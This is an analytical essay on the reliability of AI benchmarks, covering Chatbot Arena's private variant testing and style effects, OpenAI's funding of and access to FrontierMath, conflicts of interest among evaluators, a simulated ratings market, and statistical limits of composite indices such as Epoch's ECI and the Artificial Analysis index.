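Knowing the spread would still not show whether the gain is a bias. In the table's 20-point row, fresh votes would remove only the 4 of 42 points that come from luck. The other 38 would remain because Arena's voters do prefer the chosen variant. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers find the variant that suits Arena, which may not be the most capable one. If half of the real variance between variants comes from capability and half from a style that voters like, about 19 of the 38 points reflect capability and 19 reflect style.

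Unequal use of private testing can also reverse a comparison between companies. Suppose one company's variants average 10 points below another's, with a real spread of 20 points in both. If the first company privately tests 10 variants and publishes the top scorer, while the second enters one variant at random, the first will lead by about 22 points at launch and about 19 after many fresh votes. The actual advantage would probably be smaller, because the second company would use its own tests to choose a good variant, though those tests would measure Arena voters' preferences less directly.

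A reader who knew how many variants a developer had tested, and how they scored, could adjust for the developer's choice of which results to publish. Withheld results can be informative, as the section on outside assessors explains, but only to readers who know the tests took place.

### Training on what voters ask

Prompts from past battles are useful for training because some of them reappear. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Although visitors write new questions every day, one month's prompts give a developer a good idea of what the next month's will be like.

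To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Each version had the same number of training steps, but the share of training examples from Arena battles was 0%, 30% or 70%. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. The version without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% version won 42.7%, and the 70% version won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, respectively.

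If human voters had behaved the same way, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% would be worth about 200 points. But another AI model, GPT-4o, did the judging. Arena objected that the result doesn't support a claim of a 112% improvement on Arena itself, because a fixed test with an AI judge doesn't represent its leaderboard. The researchers point out that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. That is reassuring for ordinary models, but the correlation might not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt.

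The experiment shows that a modest amount of Arena data can greatly improve a small model's results on Arena-like prompts. It is weaker evidence that the improvement is specific to Arena. MMLU tests knowledge through multiple-choice questions, so better training might make the model more useful in conversation without changing its MMLU score. A second set of open-ended prompts, from people who don't use Arena, would have been a better comparison.

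### Llama 4 Maverick and the effect of style

In April 2025 Meta's choice of which model version to enter in Chatbot Arena became a public controversy. Meta had entered Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, and visitors to the leaderboard could easily mistake its score for that of the Llama 4 Maverick model released to the public. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that the experimental model was customised to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, promised to add the public version to the leaderboard, and said it would change its rules.

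New votes can't correct this kind of error. Arena may have measured the experimental model accurately, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different model. The episode also shows that at least one large developer thought it was worth tuning a model for voters' preferences.

Style is one way to win votes without being more capable. Answers can differ in length, layout and tone as well as in substance, and a voter comparing them sees everything at once. Arena can adjust for style by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

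log-odds that i beats j = difference in strength + c × difference in style,

where the style measure might be the length of the answer and the computer estimates c from the votes. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and this adds 0.2 to its log-odds. It wins 55% of the battles, and the ordinary method puts it 35 points ahead. The adjusted method compares battles in which answers differ in length, finds that voters favour longer ones in general, and gives the two models the same score.

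The adjustment covers only the features someone has measured, so it might correct for length and miss flattery. It can also remove too much. If a more capable model writes longer answers because it has more worth including, the adjustment will treat some of its advantage as style. The right correction may also vary by task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company found that style affected its search comparisons differently from ordinary chat, and went back to the unadjusted method for search while it investigated.

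Arena has found other influences on votes that are unrelated to quality. In March 2026 it began to turn 10% of its one-to-one chats into battles partway through. In these battles, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each effect in May 2026. The bias towards the left should roughly cancel out if each model appears equally often on both sides. Without a correction, the other bias could have distorted the ranking, because it would help companies whose models people already choose to chat with.

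### Rigged votes

Some people may vote to change the ranking, whatever they think of the answers. Singh and colleagues summarise other researchers' studies of this problem. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that attackers could work out which models had written the anonymous answers and target their votes at low cost. Zhao and colleagues (2024) and Min and colleagues (2025) also concluded that dishonest voting could inflate a model's rank. These studies show that the leaderboard is vulnerable, but not that a company has exploited it.

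Arena limits the number of votes from each internet address, uses checks to block automated voting, and tries to detect malicious users. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people whose voting patterns were statistically abnormal. Outsiders can't easily tell how well these measures work, because Arena removes suspicious votes before it releases data. Publishing those votes might help researchers measure the problem, but it would also help attackers learn what the filters catch.

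### Rules, owners and income in late 2026

Arena has changed several of its rules since the dispute, but developers can still choose among private scores. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer may test several unreleased variants, and only the developer receives the results. The following table compares the policy with Singh and colleagues' five main recommendations.

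| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rule in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | Developers can withdraw private variants, and their scores stay private |
| Set a public limit, such as three variants at a time | No fixed number, only the capacity of Arena's system |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No quotas; Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated or worse than cheaper ones |
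| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The rule for choosing which models appear in battles has changed the most. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published in September, a public model was more likely to appear the higher its score and the more uncertain that score was. The April version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), made the chances typically equal but still mentioned extra battles for new or leading models as an example of an exception. The current version no longer gives that example, though it allows adjustments for the user experience.

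Arena also marks a score as preliminary if the votes date from before the model's release, and removes the label once enough new votes arrive. The new votes can correct a score that was high by chance, but they don't remove the advantage a developer gains by choosing the variant that voters like best. Readers also still don't learn how many variants the developer rejected.

The rules are stricter about substituting one model for another. A developer that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model within two weeks. If the public model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be retested. These rules would cover a case like Maverick if Arena can detect the difference.

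Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekâ testlerinin kalbi şirketleşiyor*, a Turkish report that relays Bloomberg, lists Chatbot Arena's early donors as Google's data-science platform Kaggle, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Together AI. Google was therefore both a donor and a competitor on the leaderboard. After the project became a company in 2025, it raised $100 million at a valuation of $600 million, according to PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office led that round. By October 2026, the company had raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

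Arena's income comes from AI developers and other businesses. It began selling detailed evaluations in September 2025, and its annualised revenue was $30 million that December and $100 million by June 2026. In a press release, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with, and said that they use its evaluations to improve their models for practical tasks and user preferences. Arena therefore sells information about its voters' preferences to companies whose models those voters rate.

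Singh and colleagues don't claim that anyone has paid for a higher score. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can recalculate scores from the published votes. But Singh and colleagues found that the released data leaves out battles involving private variants, so outsiders can't tell from it how many variants a paying customer tried before choosing the one on the leaderboard.

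## FrontierMath: a private test paid for by a company it rates

Unlike Chatbot Arena, a benchmark with fixed questions usually has to keep them secret to avoid contamination. The research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. The benchmark contains several hundred original mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days.

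A computer marks the answers. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician who helped write the hardest problems recalls that, to make this possible, each answer had to be one exact number of about 20 digits or more, however abstract the question. A number that long is too long to guess. Under Epoch's current rules, a model submits a short program that returns its answer, which is often but not always a whole number. Nobody marks the reasoning, so a model can earn a point for a right answer reached by a bad argument, and it gets no point for a right answer if the stored one is wrong.

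These answers are also easy to memorise, because a single line of training data can hold a problem and its solution, so Epoch has published only 12 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 10 public and 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 2 public and 48 private problems in Tier 4, which is research-level mathematics. But Epoch has never had exclusive access to most of the private problems.

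### What OpenAI bought

OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI can see the questions and solutions for about 250 of them, and only the questions for the other 50. Epoch may test any company's models on the set and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. OpenAI later commissioned harder problems.

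The public learned about OpenAI's funding and access in stages. Epoch asked for permission to name its sponsor before the November announcement, but received it only shortly before 20 December 2024, when OpenAI presented its o3 model and a record FrontierMath score. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper didn't mention OpenAI. The fifth, dated 20 December, thanked OpenAI for its support but didn't disclose that the company could see most of the solutions.

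A contractor who had worked on the problems then complained in a post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. To prevent leaks, Epoch had told contributors not to email about the problems or write them up in online editors, but many contributors didn't know who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He said that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the funder or its access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later added that the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It could therefore have told all of them this without naming OpenAI, but many never heard it.

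Besiroglu also disclosed a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. *Thinking Machines* (2025) recounts that both organisations stressed this agreement in public. OpenAI also denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all. The denial is plausible, since mathematicians were still writing some of the 300 problems when OpenAI announced o3, but outsiders had no way to check it.

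OpenAI's denial covers more than the verbal agreement did. Several readers of the contractor's post pointed out that a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by comparing versions of a model on it and keeping the best. Part of the benefit would be luck, as with private variants on Chatbot Arena. If ten equally good versions each scored about 25% on 250 problems, the best result would exceed the average by up to 4 percentage points. The larger benefit would come from learning which changes improve the model's mathematics. This would make the model more capable, but also give OpenAI an advantage over its competitors.

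Epoch had a practical reason to accept the money. It had approached several other funders first, and one reader of the post estimated from pay rates in Epoch's job advertisements that the benchmark cost $400,000 to $2 million.

### The score for o3

OpenAI reported that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems, while Fortune (2025) reported less than 2% for earlier models such as GPT-4. OpenAI had run the test itself, and in December 2024 outsiders couldn't use o3, read the problems or see its answers. In January 2025, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that he believed the score was legitimate, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 independently. Epoch was still preparing the held-out problems for that test.

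Epoch's own measurements were lower than OpenAI's figure for o3. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites Epoch's ranking from September 2025, in which GPT-5 led with 24.83% and o3 was fifth. If OpenAI's figure had been comparable with Epoch's, o3 would still have been first, nine months after its announcement.

Several differences between the tests could explain the gap without any cheating. Epoch didn't finish the 300-problem set until February 2025, so OpenAI must have used an earlier collection. The model OpenAI tested in December may have differed from the one it later released. OpenAI may also have used a better harness or more computing power, which can matter a lot on FrontierMath, as the AI Security Institute's study of token limits shows. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the problem list, model version and settings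 behind its figure. Outsiders could later test the released o3, but only on the 12 public problems. If the true score were 25%, the standard error on a test that small would be about 12 percentage points.

The held-out problems allow a better check, though only Epoch can run it. A model that has memorised answers should do better on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI holds than on the other 50. The sets may differ in difficulty, so Epoch would also need to test another company's model on both for comparison. At scores of around 25%, the standard error is about 3 points on the larger set and 6 on the smaller one, so only a gap of about 13 points or more would be clear evidence. The check would also catch only copying from Epoch's solutions, because OpenAI has the held-out questions and its own mathematicians could solve them.

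### Faults in a secret test

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch released a new version on 12 June, having corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The new version has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the errors as small but critical, and reported that correcting them raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models similar.

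Most of these errors had been in the test for more than a year. Outsiders could examine only 12 FrontierMath problems, whereas all of SWE-bench Verified is public. Epoch could also compare the models' individual answers, which outsiders could not do from published percentages. If several strong models from different companies give the same 20-digit answer and it differs from the stored one, the stored answer is probably wrong.

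A wrong stored answer can help detect a leak. A model that gives the same wrong 20-digit number has probably either made the same mistake as the problem's author or seen the solution. Epoch could count these matches for OpenAI's models and for other developers' models, and publish the totals without revealing any problems.

The next table shows how quickly Tier 4 scores rose in 2026. The results cover only the private problems, which are 41 of the 43 in the corrected set. The numbers solved in the last two rows are calculated from the percentages.

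| System | Month | Version of Tier 4 | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | January | Original | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| AI co-mathematician (Google) | May | Original | 23 of 48 | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June | Corrected | 36 of 41 | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | Corrected | 40 of 41 | 97.6% |

Scores jumped between May and June because both the systems and the test improved. At least 17 of the 48 original private problems had errors. If every error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect system would have scored no more than 65%, and Google's 23 correct answers would be about three quarters of the sound problems. Some of the faulty problems may still have had the right stored answer, so the highest possible score was probably above 65%.

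GPT-6 Astra then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. Outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI's access helped with the last few problems, because Epoch AI says only that the company has exclusive access to "a subset" of the benchmark. But Anthropic's model reached 88% three months earlier without that access, so OpenAI's high score is unlikely to be mostly memorisation.

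This also counts against the harshest verdict on the arrangement, Branford and Kraft's (2026) claim in *The Benchmark Trap* that the deal between OpenAI and Epoch "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". They accept that intentional misconduct is hard to prove. Their case is strong for the December 2024 score, which OpenAI measured itself on problems it owned, but weaker for the later results, which let readers compare OpenAI's models with those of competitors who couldn't see the solutions.

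### Showing the developer the questions

When a developer runs its own model, it receives every question put to the model, as on Chatbot Arena, so using a secret test reveals the questions to the developer. The developer could save them, and the assessor can't verify that it hasn't. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that in January 2026, Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by typing Tier 4 problems into the ChatGPT website by hand because of technical problems with the usual connection.

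Google and Epoch tried to limit this exposure. When Epoch tested the Google system described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), it entered the problems and collected the answers itself, and the developers didn't see the problems or watch the system at work. The procedure is sensible, but Epoch still had to trust Google to follow it. The system had no token limit, unlike most models Epoch tests.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, treat this as half of a larger problem. Each side wants to keep some information private and needs some information from the other. Let P_D and P_A be what the developer and the assessor want to keep private, and R_D and R_A what each needs to learn. They have a mutual privacy problem when

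P_D ∩ R_A ≠ ∅ and P_A ∩ R_D ≠ ∅,

which means that each needs something the other wants to hide. For example, an assessor may need the training data to find out whether a model has seen similar questions, but the developer may regard that data as a trade secret. The developer, in turn, may want proof that the assessor is keeping to the agreed limits, and the easiest way to get it is to watch the test, which reveals the questions.

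Bucknall and colleagues argue that current practice protects developers much better than assessors. Outside testing is mostly voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an assessor's terms can refuse. Some developers offer not to retain customers' data, but it isn't clear that this covers outside tests or that an assessor could verify it. This is why some benchmark makers don't use their most secret questions on commercial models and test them on a separate "semi-private" set instead.

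Bucknall and colleagues review three ways to protect both sides:

- A neutral intermediary could see everything and pass on only what each side needs. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.
- Cryptography could let one side prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. Existing work of this kind protects the developer's model, and the authors know of no method that would prove to an assessor that a developer isn't recording the questions.
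- Secure hardware could run the test in a sealed part of a chip that neither side can inspect. An early demonstration worked for a simple benchmark, but the assessor could see the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together.

As an easier first step, they also suggest that developers give every version of a model a unique label, which would show whether the public is using the version an assessor tested. This would have removed one possible explanation for the gap in o3's scores.

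One objection is that assessors need scrutiny too, and secrecy protects bad tests. FrontierMath's errors are good evidence for this. Bucknall and colleagues find the objection compelling, and propose that an accreditation body could approve assessors, with more openness for less sensitive tests. For a mathematics benchmark, it would be simpler to have independent mathematicians check a random sample of problems in confidence. If 42% of the problems were faulty, a sample of 30 would probably contain about 13 faulty ones, enough to reveal a serious problem without showing developers any questions.

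Another objection is that developers know their own models best and can help an assessor who shares the test plan. After one outside evaluation, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the assessor find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can offer access and information without seeing the test. Assessors might then waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would stay more independent.

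Epoch's next mathematics benchmark has no secret answers. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With $300 of computing per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

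No one can leak a solution that doesn't exist yet, and an outsider can check a published proof without Epoch's answer key. Contamination remains possible, because much of a proof may already be in the literature. The test also can't distinguish between the four systems that scored zero, and a problem loses most of its value as a test once someone publishes a solution. This approach suits mathematics because a computer can check proofs, but it would be much harder to use for medical advice, for example.

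### Test makers with clients

A test maker can also have a stake in the results without selling its questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) examines companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank their models with secret tests. Its main example, Scale AI, listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while evaluating both. Such a company could choose questions that favour its clients, and outsiders wouldn't see them. It could also favour clients by accident if the same experts write training examples and judge the models' answers, because a client's model will have learned to answer the way those experts like.

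Bansal and Maini tested the accidental version with AI models in place of experts. They trained two copies of a small Mistral model on the same 10,000 instructions, one with answers from GPT-4o and the other with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies on 805 new questions. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 60.9% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers only 50.7% of the time. Claude's copy led by about 80 rating points under Claude's judgements, but the two copies were almost level under GPT-4o's.

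This is weak evidence of self-preference, because GPT-4o's result is indistinguishable from an even split. The Claude-trained copy may have been better, and Claude may have been more sensitive to the difference. The experiment does show that a model can have a large lead under one judge and none under another. Bansal and Maini report no sign of such bias in Scale AI's actual rankings. They recommend that test makers publish a statement of their financial ties. Readers would then know that a conflict exists, but not how much it has changed the scores.

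### A simulated market for ratings

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market over 40 monthly rounds, with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. The simulation lets researchers observe a model's true capability and change a benchmark's secrecy while everything else stays the same, which they can't do in the real world. In one version, language models decide how developers spend their money, whom funders support and when the regulator intervenes. In the other, fixed rules determine these choices.

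Each simulated developer has a true level of skill in six areas, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. Each benchmark gives these skills different weights, and so does each group of customers. The main measure is

gap = published score − satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match the benchmark.

A positive gap means that the benchmark overstates what customers get. Dave and colleagues compared a market in which all 13 benchmarks were public with one in which all were secret. In ten runs of each market with language models, secrecy brought the gap closer to zero on ten benchmarks and widened it on three: following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. Under fixed rules, secrecy narrowed the gap on nine.

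The widening happens because the secret questions weight skills differently from the test's public description. For example, if a developer scores 0.8 for reasoning and 0.5 for knowledge, it should score 0.605 on a clinical benchmark described as 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning. If the secret questions are really 45% knowledge and 55% reasoning, it scores 0.665, though it is no more useful to a doctor. These figures are invented, but the simulated clinical benchmark inflates scores in the same way, because developers have invested more in reasoning than in knowledge.

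The result depends on this difference in weights. When Dave and colleagues kept the tests secret but used the public weights, no benchmark's gap widened consistently. In the rule-based version, the clinical and legal gaps also didn't widen when the simulation started with a different set of benchmarks. The simulation represents contamination only through the difference in weights and doesn't directly model developers training on leaked questions, so it can't show whether the protection from leaks is worth the loss of outside checks. It does identify a risk that applies to any secret test, which is that the questions may not measure what the test is said to measure.

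Dave and colleagues also tested an evaluator paid by the developers it rates. Developers who paid could submit up to ten versions per round and keep the best score, and they got early information about what new benchmarks reward. In two runs with language models, the average gap widened by 0.011 and 0.008 compared with the same runs without payment. A wider gap is expected if developers keep the best of several scores, but two runs are too few to establish the size of the effect, and the payment scheme changed several things at once. Market concentration fell in these two runs but rose in 30 rule-based ones, and neither change is statistically reliable.

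The paper mentions FrontierMath as a real case in which a sponsor may learn what a benchmark rewards before its competitors do, but it does not simulate sponsorship. It offers its simulation as a source of hypotheses for others to test with real data and makes no predictions about actual markets.

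## Composite indices and the faults their tests share

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, AI systems now master within months tests that were meant to last for years. A composite index combines many benchmarks into one number, so its makers can replace an outdated test without starting again. Combining tests should also reduce error, since random errors in different tests tend to cancel out. The size of this reduction depends on whether the tests' errors are independent, the same condition that limits a majority vote.

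### How Epoch compares models that took different tests

Nobody runs every model on every benchmark, so a plain average would compare some models' results on easy tests with others' results on hard ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the tests along with the capability of the models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapt a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams:

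expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b))).

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that come closest to reproducing all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models took tests from both sets, because those models' scores show how much harder one set is. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

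Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles), that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The table shows that 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI are evidence of the same capability. It also shows that luck distorts capability estimates less when a benchmark's slope is steeper. If luck lifts a model from 50% to 60%, the score alone would raise its estimated capability by about 5 points on WeirdML but only 2 on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope. However, a steeper slope also means the benchmark is useful over a narrower range of capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about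 equally hard separates models well near that level and poorly elsewhere, while a test with a wide spread of difficulty has few questions at any one level, so its results are noisier.

The index uses whichever scores exist, and Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may report only their flattering results. To counter this, Epoch runs many tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are flattering. Google DeepMind, a rated developer, also helped develop the method. It paid for Ho and colleagues' paper and employs two of the five authors. But Epoch says in its *Overview* that the index is its own product, and it publishes the code so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

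### A weighted average that keeps changing

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a fixed set of tests on each model and takes a weighted average of the scores. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1, from November 2026.

| Category (25% each) | Tests and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long office projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, business software (5%); GDP.pdf, long documents (5%) |
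| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to real software (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, work at a command line (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, research tasks (15%); CritPt v2, physics (10%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience, factual recall and avoiding false answers (15%); HLE-Diamond, expert questions (10%) |

A score of 60% on FrontierCode therefore adds 9 points to the total, and 60% on GDP.pdf adds 3. The weights are a matter of judgement. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for professions such as law and finance, whose weights depend on how often each capability comes up in the profession.

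The company also revises the main index often. By November, it had dropped six of the ten tests in the January 2026 version and kept the other four only in a revised or newer form. The next table shows how these changes affected the scores of five models, each in its strongest setting. Fable 5.1's score in the middle column is calculated from its reported 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Version 4.0 (early June) | Versions 4.1 and 4.1.1 (June to early September) | Version 4.3 (September) |
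|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 63 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 66 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 61 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 61 | 47 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on 9 June. A week later, when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.1 of its index, the model scored 60. By September it scored 50, and a reader who ignored the version numbers might think it had lost nearly a quarter of its ability. Raschka (2026), who reproduces these scores in a gallery of model designs, warns that differences between versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Changes in grading also matter. In August, Artificial Analysis updated one test and the models that grade three others, and scores rose slightly.

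Falling scores do little harm if the order stays the same, but in September the order changed too. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, Willison (2026) quoted Artificial Analysis as placing it level with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1. The next day Artificial Analysis released version 4.2, in which Astra led Sol by 4 points. On version 4.3, later that month, Astra was 6 points ahead of Sol and level with Fable 5.1.

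The two tests added in version 4.2 explain only about 1 of the 4 points. Astra led Sol by 5 percentage points on GDP.pdf, worth 0.5 index points at the test's then weight of 10%, and by about 85 rating points on AA-Briefcase, worth 0.6 index points under the company's current conversion. The rest came from dropping a saturated test, changing the weights, correcting the marking, and rounding. In version 4.3, Terminal-Bench 4.0 alone accounted for 1.9 points of Astra's 6-point lead.

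Artificial Analysis said it had planned the changes for months and had held them back to keep the index stable during major launches. Each change is easy to defend, and the new versions raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 45%, which makes the index harder to game. But a company that decides which changes to bring forward after seeing a surprising result may unintentionally choose the ones that eliminate that result. Artificial Analysis could remove the doubt by publishing the old and new versions side by side for a few months.

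### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Suppose that each of n tests measures a model's capability with an error of variance v, and that the errors of any two tests have a correlation of r. The average error has a variance made up of n terms for the single tests and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs:

variance of the mean = (1/n²) × (n × v + n(n − 1) × r × v) = v × (r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding tests shrinks the second part towards zero, but v × r, the common error, remains however many tests there are. Dividing v by the total variance gives the number of independent tests that would give the same variance, n/(1 + (n − 1) × r). With r = 0.3, ten tests are equivalent to 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent ones, and no number of tests is equivalent to more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

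| Number of tests | Worth, if r = 0.1 | Worth, if r = 0.3 | Worth, if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If a single test is typically off by 6 percentage points, averaging ten independent tests reduces the typical error to 1.9 points. If the tests' errors are correlated at r = 0.3, the average is still typically off by 3.6 points. When the tests have different weights, the sum of the squared weights replaces 1/n in the formula for the variance of the average. At r = 0.3, the nine tests in the current Artificial Analysis index would reduce error about as much as 2.6 independent tests.

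Nobody knows the true value of r, because calculating it would require knowing the models' true capabilities. But there are obvious reasons why it is above zero. Several tests may use the same harness, draw on the same leaked web pages or share a grader. Since August 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna has graded three of Artificial Analysis's tests, which together made up 30% of version 4.3. If Luna graded a certain style of answer too leniently, models that write in that style would score too high on all three. For its office projects, the company instead uses a panel of judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce bias towards any one family of models.

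Comparing two models cancels some of the error their scores share. If q is the correlation between the two models' average errors, the variance of the difference between their scores is 2 × (1 − q) times the variance of one score. With a typical error of 3.6 points each, the difference is typically off by 5.2 points if q is 0 and by 2.3 if q is 0.8. Faulty questions that lower every model's score by the same amount do not affect the comparison, which may be why Epoch's corrections to FrontierMath raised scores without much change in the ranking. Errors specific to one developer's models, such as those from heavy training on test-like material, do not cancel.

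Epoch publishes a 90% credible interval for each model, the range that should contain its capability with 90% probability. In Epoch's statistical model, each benchmark has its own noise level, and noise is independent across benchmarks. If real errors are correlated, the intervals are too narrow. Ho and colleagues note a related weakness. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, the method would in effect count it twice, even though the split added no information.

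### SWE-bench: a fault that two tests share

The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how a fault can spread through an index. OpenAI audited it in February 2026, found broken problems and signs of leaked answers, and recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead. In July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were also broken.

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both take past changes to real software and mark a solution by running tests on the code. Tests written for one particular fix may reject a different but correct one because they depend on details the task doesn't give, such as the name of a function. An index that included both benchmarks would treat them as two sources of evidence, though the same kind of fault could lower scores on both. If every broken task rejected correct solutions, the highest honest score would be about 84%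 on SWE-bench Verified and 70% on the public part of SWE-bench Pro.

The basic ECI formula has no term for such a ceiling. If a perfect solver could score only 84% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, the formula would place it just 1 point above a model that scored 80.9%, the best published score at the time of the audit. The benchmark would then do little to distinguish the strongest models, and the index would have to rely on its other tests.

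Faults of this kind can hurt some models more than others. A model can't work out an unstated function name from the question, but it can supply the name if it has memorised the original fix. A faulty question can therefore become a test of memory, which favours the models with the most contaminated training data. The 31 nearly impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6 percentage points on the 500-problem test.

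OpenAI was well placed to find these faults. When a strong model keeps failing a problem, there is a fair chance the problem is faulty, and OpenAI could run its models many times and pay engineers to check the failures. It also knows its own training data. But a developer can choose which tests to audit, so even accurate audits can mislead when taken together. Suppose a developer leads its rival by 4 points on five benchmarks and trails by 4 on five others, so their averages are equal. All ten benchmarks have similar faults. If the developer exposes the faults in two of the benchmarks where it trails, and the index drops those two, it leads by an average of 1 point on the remaining eight.

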